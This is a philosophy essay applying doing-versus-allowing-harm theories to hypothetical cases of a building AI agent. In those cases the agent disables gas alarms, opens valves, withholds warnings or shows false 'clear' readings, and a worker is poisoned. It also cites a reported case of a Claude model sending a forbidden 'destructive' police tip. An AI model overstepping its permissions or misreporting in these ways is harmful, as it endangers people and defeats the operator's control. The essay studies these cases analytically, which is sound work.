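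The council comparison suggests that the agent is the deployment, meaning the post the operator created, with its permissions, records and continuing tasks. The new run fills the same post, answers the same staff and can read what the earlier run told them, so on this view it inherits the earlier run's reply. A different company's model would also inherit the reply if the operator installed one that afternoon, but a copy of the original model in another building would not.

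This is plausible as a rule about who should send the correction, but less convincing as a claim about the new run's agency. Unruh defends the self-other divide by starting from the special relationship human beings have to their own bodies and actions, without which we could hardly think of ourselves as individual agents. A run that learns of the two o'clock reply by reading a file has no such relationship to it. It is easier to say that the operator persists, and that it lets itself do harm if nobody corrects the message.

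The police tip supports this view. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on September 28, more than ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. If detectives had been following the tip during those nine days, people would naturally have complained that Anthropic had started something and not yet stopped it. Few would have blamed the other copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 running at the time.

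## Judging a disabled safeguard: the removal of barriers to harm

In Alarm, the agent switches off the alarm, but the gas comes from a leak that the agent did not start. If the line between doing and allowing harm depends on whether the agent's own contribution was an action, the agent does harm. If it depends on where the danger came from, the agent merely allows harm, because the gas was already on its way to the worker. In most cases, acting and starting the danger are either both present or both absent. The agent in Valve does both by opening the gas valve, while the agent in Silence sends nothing and starts no danger. Removing a barrier is an action that doesn't start the danger, which is why Foot and Quinn agree about Push and Non-Interpose but not about Alarm.

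### Nets, respirators and trapdoors

Philosophers often call these safety-net cases, after a pair of examples by Jeff McMahan. Someone jumps from the top of a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net where it will catch them. In the first example, the jumper's enemy takes the net away. In the second, the firefighter moves it to another building, where it will break the fall of two other people. The jumper dies in both. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* reports that McMahan thinks the enemy does harm and the firefighter merely allows it.

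McMahan's respirator cases have the same structure. A patient is being kept alive by a machine. In one case an enemy sneaks into the hospital and turns it off, and in the other a doctor does so with official sanction. McMahan's verdict on the doctor fits the view that a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die rather than killing them, which Bronner calls the Standard View in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (2018). In Samuel Rickless's version, a doctor has just connected one patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it, so the doctor unplugs the first to save the five.

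Two other cases prompt opposite judgments. In one, from Bennett, a client telephones his accountant to stop a donation to an impoverished village. Few people would say that the call kills the villagers. In the other, Gallows, an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever. Pulling the lever only removes the floor that was holding him up, yet whoever pulls it obviously kills him.

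### Treating every removal as doing harm

Quinn and Bennett both count all these cases as doing harm. For Quinn, the remover's most direct contribution to the death is an action, taking away the net. For Bennett, very few of the ways the remover could have moved would have taken the net away. On both accounts, the agent in Alarm does harm, whoever installed the alarm.

The best argument for this position is that the enemy and the firefighter make exactly the same change. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, propose that you let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision about it. The net would have stayed where it was if the firefighter had decided nothing, so moving it causes the jumper's death. The firefighter's right to move the net may make this permissible, but it does not change what he did. (Persson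 and Savulescu would not usually say that the remover kills. The disease or the fall does that, and the remover causes it to.)

They support this with a case about a person's own death, where moral opinions are less likely to interfere because few people think that killing oneself is worse than letting oneself die. A man shelters from a blizzard beside a fire he has to keep feeding. If he stays inside and stops adding wood, he lets himself die of cold. If he walks out into the snow, he causes his own death, even though he has only given up protection he was providing for himself. An agent that stops checking a gas sensor resembles the man who lets the fire go out, and an agent that switches off an alarm resembles the man who walks outside.

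The cancelled donation is the hardest case for this position. Bennett can classify the telephone call with pushing because he thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight. Persson and Savulescu agree, and find it absurd that withdrawing aid could be wrong where never supplying it would have been permissible. Quinn cannot give Bennett's answer, because he thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. He conceded that his account might need "special amendments" for some withdrawals of aid, but, as *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* notes, he never explained them. Without them, his account implies that a doctor who unplugs one patient to save five does harm just as someone who pushes a boulder does.

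### Treating every removal as allowing harm

On the usual reading of Foot, removing a barrier is enabling, and enabling is a way of allowing. Rickless defends this view for all safety-net cases. The view is appealing in Alarm because the agent's command adds no gas to the room and the worker suffers the same harm he was already facing.

The enemy who takes the net seems to be a counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. If a passer-by with no grudge moved the net from under one person to save five, Rickless thinks the passer-by would merely allow the one to die, as the firefighter does.

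Woollard tests this reply by giving both removers the same motive. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped at the top of another burning building. Woollard thinks that if he takes back his own net from under the jumper, he merely allows the jumper's death and acts permissibly, but that if he takes the jumper's net, he does harm and acts wrongly. Malice cannot explain this contrast. Rickless could still say that the man who takes the jumper's net allows a death and also commits a theft. But if nobody else needed the net, the man could surely take it without permission to save Violet, so the theft alone does not seem serious enough to make his act wrong.

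Rickless treats Gallows as an exception. The man on the trapdoor is under no threat until someone pulls the lever, so pulling it initiates a harmful sequence and counts as doing harm. This is plausible, but it makes the verdict depend on whether a threat already existed.

That question matters for gas valves because a closed valve is a barrier to the gas behind it. Rickless can say that gas in an ordinary supply pipe threatens nobody, so the agent in Valve starts the harmful sequence by letting it out. But suppose a pressure regulator has failed further up the pipe, and an engineer has closed the valve to keep the escaping gas out of the boiler room. The gas is now a threat, and the valve is a safeguard against it. By Rickless's reasoning, an agent that opens the valve merely allows the poisoning, even though it sends the same command as in Valve and the gas reaches the worker through the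 same opening.

Foot may not have held this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* mention that Woollard reads her differently. On Woollard's reading, someone who removes the victim's own barrier sustains the harmful sequence, and so does harm. But by Foot's definition, anyone who removes a working barrier sustains the sequence, whoever owns the barrier, so her definitions need something more to separate sustaining from enabling.

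### McMahan's rule

McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), looked for the empirical criteria that govern how people use "killing" and "letting die" when someone withdraws aid or protection. His rule has two conditions. Someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm if and only if

1. they provided the barrier, and
2. the barrier is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative.

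A barrier is self-sustaining if it needs nothing more from its provider, and operative once it is protecting someone. The rule rests on the idea that people who stop partway through helping are in much the same position as people who never help. But if the victim is already safe and needs no more help, removing the protection puts them back in danger.

The enemy does harm because he did not provide the net. The firefighter merely allows harm because he provided the net and nobody has landed in it yet, even though it is self-sustaining in that it stands up by itself. The rule also gives the expected verdicts on the client who stops the donation and the doctor who unplugs one patient to save five.

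Gallows is a harder case for McMahan because his account may make the verdict depend on who owns the trapdoor, and ownership can hardly determine whether the executioner does harm or merely allows it. If the executioner owns the trapdoor, the condemned man needs the continued use of the executioner's property to stay alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the trapdoor may then count as not self-sustaining, so that the executioner merely allows the hanging.

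Other objections concern people who remove their own barriers for poor reasons. Suppose a man takes his net from under the jumper because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Kai Draper calls the agent in a very similar case "quite clearly a murderer", but by McMahan's rule he merely allows the death. Woollard accepts McMahan's classification here and suggests that we are reacting to the fact that the man acted. She thinks the line between action and inaction also matters morally, so taking back a net can be worse than never lending it, even if both merely allow harm.

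Persson and Savulescu add a case about an aquarium. McMahan accepts that if a man takes fish out of the tank in which he keeps them, having bred them himself, he lets them die, because he provided the water. But if a fish from the sea has got into the tank, the man apparently kills that fish and lets the others die when he takes them all out.

They also describe a case called Shock, in which a patient is receiving a drug from a machine. His body has adapted to the drug so thoroughly that when someone switches the machine off, he dies of shock and not of his disease. The withdrawal creates a new cause of death. Something similar could happen in the office building if the agent has been running a fan to clear gas from the boiler room, and stopping it suddenly draws exhaust fumes back down the chimney. If the fumes poison the worker, the agent has done more than stop protecting him, because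 the fumes would not have been there if it had never started the fan. The rule should therefore cover only threats that the barrier was holding back.

### Four versions of Alarm

The original case did not specify who installed the alarm or whether it needed the agent's help to work. Four versions specify both. In each, gas has begun to leak, an alarm would have warned the worker in time, and, because of the agent's conduct, he gets no warning.

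In the first version, the building's owners installed the alarm years ago, and the agent switches it off. In the second, the agent installed the alarm itself by connecting a sensor to a siren. The alarm now runs unaided, and the agent switches it off. In the third, there is no separate alarm. The agent has been reading the sensor every minute, ready to send a warning, and it stops reading. In the fourth, the agent has set up an alarm that will switch itself on at noon, early enough to save the worker, but deletes it at 11:55.

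| Version | Did the agent provide the barrier? | Is it self-sustaining? | Is it operative? | Verdict by McMahan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others installed the alarm | No | Yes | Makes no difference | Doing |
| The agent installed it, and it runs unaided | Yes | Yes | Open to dispute | Doing if operative, otherwise allowing |
| The agent reads the sensor every minute | Yes | No | Makes no difference | Allowing |
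| The agent's alarm is not yet switched on | Yes | Yes | No | Allowing |

Quinn agrees about the first and third versions, since switching off an alarm is an action and not reading a sensor is an inaction. He disagrees about the fourth, because the agent's most direct contribution is deleting the alarm. (If the alarm had needed the agent to switch it on at noon, the deletion would explain the poisoning only by explaining why the agent did not do so. Quinn would then also say that the agent merely allowed the harm.)

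The firefighter's net was already in place and needed no further action. McMahan classes the firefighter as allowing the jumper's death only because he counts the net as inoperative until someone lands in it. An alarm that is switched on but has not yet sounded seems to be in the same position, even though the second version looks like a simple case of doing harm because the alarm also needs no further action. By this standard, the agent merely allows the poisoning if it disables its own alarm before the siren starts, but does harm if it silences the siren a minute later.

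To avoid this result, we could say that an alarm becomes operative as soon as someone switches it on, because it starts taking readings, whereas a net does nothing until someone falls into it. But some detectors take no readings and only close a circuit when gas reaches them. It would be strange if the agent's relation to the poisoning depended on which kind of detector it had bought.

A more important difference may be that the worker relied on the alarm. McMahan's jumper leapt before the firefighter brought the net, but the worker may have gone into the boiler room only because he knew that an alarm was monitoring for gas. The 1993 version of the rule can partly account for this, because it covers only agents who are "not causally responsible" for the victim's need for protection. If the agent's alarm persuaded the worker to go in, the agent is partly responsible for the danger he was in.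 But Persson and Savulescu report that McMahan later dropped this condition. On his later view, someone who gives a person a fatal disease and then disconnects them from life support kills them by infecting them, and only lets them die by disconnecting them. By the same reasoning, if the agent killed the worker, it did so by installing the alarm. That is hard to believe, because installing it was a sensible precaution, and the trouble began when the agent switched it off.

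### Who provided the alarm?

It is obvious whether the firefighter who moves the net is the one who put it up, but with software, the answer may depend on what we count as the agent. Suppose one run of the model set up the alarm on Monday, and on Tuesday a new run of the same model reads about it in the building's records and switches it off. If each run is a separate agent, Tuesday's run removed a barrier that another agent provided, so it did harm. If the agent is the deployment, it withdrew its own barrier, as in the second version of the case. On either view, a copy of the model in another building did not provide the alarm.

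We could instead say that the operator provided the alarm through the agent, as an employer provides a guard rail that a carpenter builds. But then the operator also provided any alarm that its human engineers installed. If the owners who installed the first alarm also operate the agent, the first two versions of the case would no longer differ.

McMahan can solve part of the problem, because he allows one person to remove a barrier on behalf of another. If a doctor disconnects a patient from the person whose body is supporting the patient, at that person's request, the doctor merely lets the patient die. McMahan also allows people to act as a team, which explains why a second firefighter may move the first one's net. So if the operator provided the alarm and tells the agent to switch it off, the agent acts on the operator's behalf. If the agent switches it off to keep the heating on schedule,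 and the operator would have forbidden this, the agent is more like the enemy who removes the net.

Many cases fall between these two. The operator may have given the agent a function for switching off alarms so that it could help with tests and repairs. The operator has then permitted the agent to call the function, but has not asked it to do so whenever the agent finds it useful. Instructions or maintenance policies may show what the operator wanted, but an operator who never imagined the situation may have had no view about it.

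Two runs could be a team in McMahan's sense, since they share a post and a set of tasks. If Monday's run left a note in which it asked later runs to keep the alarm on until the contractor had finished, then Tuesday's run was not acting on its behalf when it switched the alarm off. Without such a note, it is unclear what acting on behalf of a finished run would mean. An investigator could restore Monday's run and ask it, but its answer might depend on how the investigator described the leak.

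### Does the alarm run by itself?

McMahan's other condition, whether the aid is self-sustaining, seems more factual. But as Persson and Savulescu explain, he counts aid as not self-sustaining if keeping it going uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even if the provider doesn't have to act again. For example, a life-support machine may run for weeks without anyone touching it, and he still thinks its provider merely lets the patient die by switching it off.

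Persson and Savulescu object that this brings morality into a distinction McMahan wanted to keep morally neutral. The resources that properly belong to someone are those they have a right to use, so the rule may classify a withdrawal as letting die because the withdrawal is permissible. They compare this to saying that a mother who does not feed her baby kills it because she acts wrongly, a mistake McMahan warns against. McMahan could reply that an investigator can look up who owns a machine without deciding whether the owner may switch it off. This is true of legal title, but less clearly true of what "properly" belongs to someone. Woollard argues instead that ownership should be part of the distinction.

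For software, it can be hard to tell whether a safeguard needs further help from the agent. An alarm like the one in the second version would usually run as a scheduled job, in which a server checks the sensor every minute without any output from the model. But the job may run under the agent's account. The agent would then do nothing to keep the job going, yet the job would stop if the operator closed the account, so it is unclear whether the alarm "requires more of the agent", in McMahan's phrase. Suppose the agent finishes its other tasks and closes the account itself, knowing that this will stop the alarm. By McMahan's rule, the agent merely allows the poisoning if keeping the account open counts as continuing to provide aid. Otherwise, it may have done harm.

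The alarm can also depend on an account that the agent has to renew every 30 days. A sensible way to apply the rule here is to ask whether the alarm would have lasted through the danger without any more help from the agent. Suppose the agent deletes the alarm on day 5 and the gas poisons the worker on day 6. The alarm would have needed no help in that time, so it counts as self-sustaining. If the agent instead leaves the alarm alone but lets the account expire, and the gas poisons the worker on day 31, then the alarm was not self-sustaining, and the agent merely allowed the harm.

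This interpretation deals with renewals but not with resources. The scheduled job uses server time and electricity, which the operator pays for. If these resources belong to the operator, the job uses nothing of the agent's, and most safeguards that an agent sets up and leaves running are self-sustaining. If the operator has allotted them to the agent and they count as the agent's own, hardly any of those safeguards are self-sustaining. McMahan did not have to consider a provider that can use an account but may own nothing.

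### Spoiling a barrier without removing it

An agent can also leave its barrier in place but make it dangerous. Kingma and Woollard (2024), in *Can You Do Harm to Your Fetus?*, treat a pregnant woman's body as a barrier between the fetus and harm. They argue that contaminating such a barrier is morally different from a standard case of doing harm, because the contamination affects the victim only through the victim's use of the barrier. If nobody were using the barrier, the agent could do the same thing without hurting anyone.

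Reed and Hershenov (2026), in *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, reply that a victim's dependence on the agent may make a harm less serious, but it doesn't show that the agent did not wrongfully harm the victim. Hershenov adds the example of a modern Medici who builds up a tolerance to poison, then poisons an anaemic enemy by giving her a transfusion. The enemy needs the blood, but the Medici does not merely give less help than she could have, because she uses the transfusion to deliver the poison.

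Suppose the agent in the third version shows each sensor reading on a screen beside the boiler-room door. If the agent stops updating the screen and the screen goes blank, it has stopped providing protection. If the agent keeps showing "clear" as the gas builds up, the worker comes to harm only because he uses the screen, as Kingma and Woollard describe. But the false reading also leads him to go through the door, as the false reply does in Message. Showing the false reading is therefore much closer to the Medici's transfusion than to withdrawing a net.

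### Making removal a third category

Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think safety-net cases are neither standard doings nor standard allowings. Hanser calls them cases of preventing people from being saved, while Hall calls them denials of resources. Hall argues that their moral status, unlike that of an ordinary killing or failure to rescue, depends largely on who has a right to the resource.

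Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, uses a cart to explain their version. Sue pushes a cart, which rolls down a hill and injures Bill. She does harm because she acts and a complete causal process connects her action to the injury. If the cart is already rolling and she could stop it with a rock but doesn't, neither condition holds, and she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the rolling cart, she acts, but no complete causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill. Barry and Øverland call this enabling harm and, unlike Foot, do not treat it as a kind of allowing.

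Their best argument for a third category is that it explains why the other two have caused so much disagreement. Nearly everyone agrees about the first two carts, whatever they think Sue knew or intended. People disagree about the removed rock, and they are more likely to say that Sue does harm if she knew Bill would be badly injured and could easily have left the rock alone. Barry and Øverland support this with surveys. Both conditions hold in Alarm, so a strong feeling that the agent does harm there may come partly from its foresight and from how easily it could have left the alarm on.

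On Barry and Øverland's account, the agent enables harm in the first, second and fourth versions of Alarm, and merely allows it in the third, where it just stops reading the sensor. This classification does not depend on who provided the alarm or whether it runs by itself, but it also does not settle how hard the agent's conduct is to justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanser thinks that preventing someone from being saved is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. Barry and Øverland rank enabling between allowing and doing harm, so an agent must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. An investigator who follows Hanser or Hall still needs to know who owned the alarm to judge how hard the conduct is to justify.

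The third category works least well in cases where the person who removes the barrier plainly does harm. Woollard describes a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Victor's own car is in its path and would stop it, but Bob drives the car away. No energy passes from Bob to Victor, so on Barry and Øverland's account Bob seems only to enable the harm. Woollard thinks Bob does the harm, because he took away something that belonged to Victor and was protecting him.

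### Triggers, valves and wiring

In *Causation by Disconnection* (2000), Schaffer argues that some causes have no physical connection with their effects. Many guns work this way. When the gun is cocked, a catch holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the catch out of the way, and the spring drives the striker into the cartridge. The shooter has removed a barrier, and the energy that fires the bullet comes from the spring and the gunpowder. But nobody thinks the shooter merely allows the victim's death, or that it would matter morally if the finger pushed the striker directly instead.

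Guns are a problem for the view that every removal of a barrier merely allows harm, unless its defenders treat them like Gallows and say that the shooter starts a new sequence. They are also a problem for the view that doing harm requires energy to pass from the agent to the victim. Barry and Øverland do not require this. In another of their cases, Sue removes a rock that was holding a cart still at the top of a hill. She gives the cart no energy but releases energy it had stored, and they count this as a complete causal process. By the same reasoning, the person who pulls the lever in Gallows does harm.

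Woollard asks what transferring energy and releasing it have in common, and whether anything else could complete a process. She notes that a registrar's pronouncement, a donation through internet banking, or a new law can be part of an intact sequence, though energy and momentum do not straightforwardly apply to them. Barry and Øverland do not try to cover such cases. A tool call resembles the bank donation because what matters about it is how the receiving program handles the text.

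The command `set_valve(boiler_gas, open)` could work in two ways. In one kind of valve, a spring holds the valve shut, and the command powers a coil that pulls it open. In the other, a spring pushes the valve open, a powered coil holds it shut, and the command cuts the power. The model generates the same text and receives the same confirmation in both cases. If doing harm required a transfer of energy, the agent would do harm with the first valve but not with the second. An electrician could then change whether the agent does harm by replacing the valve, without the agent or the worker knowing.

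Looking more closely at the first valve does not strengthen the transfer test. The controller sends power by turning on an electronic switch, which lets through current that the switch had been blocking, so at that scale the agent has removed a barrier here too.

Barry and Øverland's broader account avoids this difficulty, because opening either valve releases gas that was under pressure. But its verdict depends on timing. Suppose gas is leaking along a pipe towards the boiler room and an automatic valve is about to shut it off. If the agent disables the valve just before it closes, the agent enables the harm, because it removes an obstacle from the path of moving gas, like Sue removing the rock from the path of the rolling cart. If the agent waits until the valve has closed and then opens it, the agent does harm, because it releases gas that the valve was holding back, like Sue freeing the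 stationary cart. McMahan's rule gives a similar result if the agent itself installed the valve, because the valve is not yet operative in the first case but is in the second. If someone else installed it, the agent does harm by McMahan's rule in both cases.

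## Asking whose resources were involved: Woollard's account and an agent that owns nothing

McMahan's rule depends on who provided a barrier and whether it still needs the provider's help. Woollard thinks the simpler question of whose barrier it was underlies both conditions. Suppose you keep money in an account whose interest goes to a poor village each month, and the villagers have lived on that interest for over a year. The payments need nothing further from you and are already feeding people, so the aid seems both self-sustaining and operative. Yet Woollard thinks you would merely allow harm by withdrawing the money, because it is yours. You might owe the villagers some notice, but she doesn't think this would make the withdrawal a case of doing harm.

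Woollard's account therefore depends on what belongs to whom. This makes it easier to apply to Bob and Victor, who have cars, than to a software agent, which owns nothing.

### Which facts are part of the sequence

Woollard starts from Foot's idea that a harm results from a particular sequence, and adds a way to tell which facts are part of it. In the interview with Marshall, she imagines someone explaining how Jones died. Lightning struck a tree, which fell on Jones and crushed his skull. Nobody would add that Jones wasn't wearing steel armour, although armour would have saved him. Its absence is only a background condition of his death. Woollard calls a fact substantial if it is the kind that can be part of a sequence.

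Most substantial facts are positive, meaning that they are facts about what is the case. Woollard separates positive facts from negative ones using a version of Bennett's count of options, extended to objects. For example, a fact about where a car is counts as positive if it would be false in most of the places the car could be. Her 2015 book also treats a fact as positive if it puts something above a certain point on a natural scale, such as a temperature over 28 degrees, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Doing and Allowing Harm*.

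A negative fact can also be substantial if it contradicts what people normally presuppose. Suppose Bob pumps all the oxygen out of a bedroom while someone sleeps there. The room's lack of oxygen is a negative fact, but people take oxygen for granted, so Woollard treats its absence as a change in the world rather than as background.

An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from its behaviour to the harm. It merely allows the harm if a non-substantial fact breaks the chain, which can happen even when the agent acts. Suppose the boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob's own car is parked in its path. Bob drives the car away to get to hospital. Driving is a positive fact about Bob, but it matters to Victor's death only because it left no car in the boulder's way. Woollard checks this by supposing that the missing car made no difference, perhaps because the boulder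 was too big for a car to stop. Bob's driving would then make no difference either. The missing car is a non-substantial fact here, so it breaks the chain and Bob merely allows the death.

In the earlier version, where the car is Victor's, Bob does the harm. The car's absence is still a negative fact, but Woollard counts it as part of the sequence leading to Victor's death because the protection was his own. She calls such a fact "relatively substantial" because it is part of that sequence and not of others. For example, if plants later grow where the car used to block the sun, its absence is only a background condition of their growth.

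So a missing barrier continues the chain if it would have been the victim's and breaks the chain if it would have been the agent's. One sentence in Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* seems to say the reverse, that the chain breaks at a fact about something that belongs to the victim. That sentence is probably a slip, because the same article explains Non-Interpose by the absence of Bob's own car, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the victim's missing barrier as part of the sequence.

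Belonging, in Woollard's sense, is a moral relation that requires less than legal ownership. Something belongs to a person if they have a privileged say over its current use and may exercise that say for their own purposes. A rented or borrowed car, for example, belongs to its driver. In an endnote to the 2013 article, Woollard extends the rule to other people's property. A third party's barrier counts as the victim's if its provider intends the victim to use it. If the victim is not using it and the provider doesn't intend him to, it counts as the agent's. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, reports that Woollard's book also includes barriers to which the victim has a claim not based on need.

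### Why it should matter whose it is

Woollard's distinction between doing and allowing harm depends on property. Some readers will object to this, but Woollard replies that it should, because the distinction is fundamentally between behaviour that intrudes on someone and behaviour that does not.

The argument begins with Quinn. If we were permitted to kill a man whenever others would gain more than he would lose, any duty to spare him would depend only on how the losses and gains compared, and he would have no say in the matter. Quinn concludes that the man's body would then seem "to belong to the human community". A body is someone's own only if his say over it can outweigh the greater needs of others.

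Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn's argument supports almost any set of rights. We could give people strong rights over the upper half of their bodies and weak rights over the lower half, and they would still have some say that outweighed other people's needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she finds nothing in the argument that makes rights against interference especially worth respecting.

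Woollard answers with the idea of imposition, which she takes from Frances Kamm. Kamm compares a driver who swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian with one who does so to save a pedestrian from some other danger. Both make the same effort, but the first driver is keeping himself from imposing on someone, while the second is imposed on to meet someone else's need.

Woollard defines two kinds of imposition. In causal imposition, a chain of substantial facts leads from one person's behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to another. In normative imposition, morality requires a person to make some substantial fact about their own body or resources true for someone else's sake. Doing harm causally imposes on the victim, while a strict ban on allowing harm would normatively impose on everyone who could help.

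For something to be yours, you need two kinds of protection. A laptop is not really yours if other people may use it whenever they like. Nor is it really yours if, in an example from *The New Trolley Problem*, you must type out strangers' work on it whenever this would help them more than it would burden you. The doctrine of doing and allowing gives you both protections, since it restricts what others may do to your things and lets you refuse to use your things to help them. Howard-Snyder's rights over half a body would not give you both.

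Bennett's work suggests a further objection, that we could imagine a relation like belonging that treats doing and allowing harm alike, so that others may neither damage my body nor let it come to harm. Woollard replies that I would then have authority over other people's bodies, because they would have to use them to protect me, and nobody would be free to use their own. She does not think the protections that come with belonging are absolute. Your body is still yours if you must sometimes risk it to save a drowning child, just as your garden is still yours if the council may dig it up to mend a pipe.

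This defence is conditional. Anyone who rejects the doctrine must also give up the belief that anything, even a body, genuinely belongs to anyone. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this convincing but doubts that Woollard's way of classifying cases exactly fits her justification for the doctrine. She designed her analysis of doing and allowing to match judgements about cases, and nothing guarantees that it draws the line where protecting people from imposition requires. The gap may be small for human beings, who have things to protect and things to withhold.

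### The account applied to the four cases

Message is the most straightforward case for Woollard's account. Every fact in the sequence from the reply to the poisoning is positive, so the agent does harm, provided that the reply led the worker to open the door. The worker's choice doesn't change this. In Bennett's example, a servant unknowingly delivers poisoned food. The death depends on what the servant does, but he doesn't choose to cause it, and the poisoner still does the harm.

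Woollard's account also handles the description that caused trouble for Foot, in which the reply merely removed the worker's caution. Even if his caution was a barrier, it belonged to him, so removing it counts as doing harm, whichever description the investigator chooses.

In Silence, the relevant fact is that the agent sent no warning. This is normally a negative fact, so the agent merely allows the harm. The count of options can still change this verdict if the operator gives the agent enough alert functions. The verdict also assumes that nobody took a warning for granted.

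Valve is a harder case. The agent's command matters only because it left the pipe open, and "the valve is open" may be a negative fact. A typical quarter-turn valve is shut at one end of its range and lets some gas through at nearly every other position, so most positions would make that statement true. If so, opening the valve looks like driving Bob's own car out of the boulder's path.

Woollard meets the same problem with guns. Pulling the trigger removes a catch, and if Bob owns the gun, the catch is his, so he seems merely to allow the shooting. She replies that the catch is both a barrier and part of the sequence, because it keeps the spring coiled and so helps to create the pressure that fires the bullet. She amends her rule so that the absence of an agent's own resource continues the sequence if that resource contributes to the harm. A closed valve similarly helps to keep gas in the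 pipe under pressure, but the comparison is imperfect because the gas supplier creates that pressure.

A more secure argument for the same verdict is that, if the operator keeps the valve shut partly to protect people in the boiler room, the valve is a third party's barrier intended for the worker's use, so the agent does harm by opening it. On Woollard's account, unlike Rickless's, the agent also does harm by opening the valve that an engineer closed after a regulator failed, and the valve's wiring makes no difference.

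On Woollard's account, we can't say whether the agent in Alarm does or allows harm until we know whose alarm it is. The agent's command matters only because it left the worker without a siren, so the answer depends on whether the siren's absence breaks the chain between the command and the harm.

### Three owners for one alarm

The agent runs on computers that belong to the operator or a cloud company, signs in with credentials the operator issued, and acts through tools the operator bought. It owns none of these resources, which is a problem for an account that asks whose resources were involved. Woollard's endnote partly solves the problem by counting some of other people's property as the agent's, but the results then depend on arrangements that can't be seen in the command.

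Suppose the worker bought the alarm himself and connected it to the building's network, and the agent switches it off. The missing alarm is like Victor's car, so the agent does harm.

Now suppose the alarm belongs to the operator. If the operator installed it to warn people in the boiler room, it counts as the worker's, and the agent again does harm. If the operator installed it only to protect the boiler and the worker doesn't use it, it counts as the agent's, and switching it off merely allows the poisoning. If the worker has come to rely on hearing this boiler alarm, it falls into neither of the endnote's groups. The condition from the book may help here, because a contract or a safety law might give him a claim to a working alarm regardless of his need.

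The operator's intention can also change. If the operator tells the agent to take the alarm out of service, it no longer intends the worker to use the alarm. Unless the worker has some other claim to the alarm, disabling it then counts as merely allowing harm, although the same command would have counted as doing harm before the instruction.

Finally, suppose the vendor, the company that provides the agent to the operator, also supplies the alarm. The vendor's servers monitor the sensor and sound the siren, and one subscription pays for both the alarm and the agent. If we treat the agent and the alarm as parts of one service, the agent is withdrawing its own protection and merely allows the poisoning, even if the staff have relied on the alarm for a year, as the villagers relied on the interest. If we instead treat the vendor as a third party that supplies the alarm for the staff, the agent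 does harm. The agent also does harm on a third description, in which the rented alarm belongs to the operator until the subscription ends, as a rented car belongs to its driver, and the operator intends it for the worker.

| Whose alarm it is | What else is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's | Nothing further needed | Doing |
| The operator's | The operator intends it to protect the worker | Doing |
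| The operator's | It is there only for the boiler, and the worker does not use it | Allowing |
| The vendor's | The alarm counts as the agent's own | Allowing |
| The vendor's | The vendor or operator supplies it for the worker | Doing |

An investigator can settle most of these questions by reading contracts and asking the operator what the alarm was for. Gathering these facts is inconvenient, but the need for them doesn't make the account indeterminate. The verdict on the vendor's alarm, however, still depends on whether the vendor's property counts as the agent's own, even after the investigator has read every contract.

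### Giving the agent something of its own

One possible repair is to count the operator's property as the agent's, since the agent works only for the operator and uses only what the operator supplies. But then the operator's alarm is the agent's to withdraw, and the agent merely allows the poisoning even when it disobeys the operator by switching the alarm off. An employee who disabled the office fire alarm because he wanted quiet could use the same defence. The repair also leads to a contradiction if the operator is one person and she goes into the boiler room herself. The alarm then belongs to both the victim and the agent, so its absence both continues the chain and breaks it.

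Another repair treats whatever the operator permits the agent to use as the agent's own sphere. This is closer to Woollard's thin idea of belonging, which covers a borrowed car. But permission to operate something is not always permission to use it for one's own purposes. A caretaker may have a key to every flat in a building, but that does not make the flats his. If every function the agent is permitted to call fell within its sphere, the operator could turn doing harm into allowing harm by granting more access.

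The repair works better if it covers only resources that the operator lets the agent use at its own discretion. The operator might, for example, give the agent an hour of server time each day to divide among its tasks. If the agent has been spending some of that time reading a gas sensor and then spends it on the heating schedule instead, it withdraws something of its own and so merely allows the poisoning. If it switches off the building's alarm, which the operator lets it control only for tests, it does harm. Both verdicts are plausible. But many operators never say which permissions the agent may use at its own discretion, and the software usually records only whether the agent may call a function.

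The third repair is to let convention decide. People could agree, for instance, that every safety device in a building belongs to the people it protects, whoever paid for it. The agent would then do harm under all three allocations. Woollard expects conventions to have some influence, since she thinks rules about resources other than bodies depend heavily on how a society lets people own and use them. A convention would give clear verdicts once people had adopted it. Until then, an investigator who relies on one is proposing a rule, and another could propose a different one.

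The second repair, in its narrower form, seems the best of the three. It follows Woollard's reason for treating borrowed things as ours, and it gives an operator some incentive to state what the agent may use freely. But it only helps to classify outputs. The permission to allow harm exists because people need to keep their bodies and belongings mostly for their own use, and an hour of server time does not give an agent purposes that anyone has to protect. Woollard doubts that even a driverless car's body belongs to it in the way that ours belong to us. If requiring the agent to send a warning in Silence imposed on anyone, it would impose on the operator, who would have to give up only the resources needed for one message.

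### What people presuppose about a new agent

On Woollard's account, an agent's silence can do harm if it goes against what people normally presuppose. She explains Foot's absent actor this way. Everyone takes it for granted that actors turn up, so his absence is a substantial fact and he spoils the performance. Whether the agent in Silence resembles the actor depends on what people take for granted about building agents.

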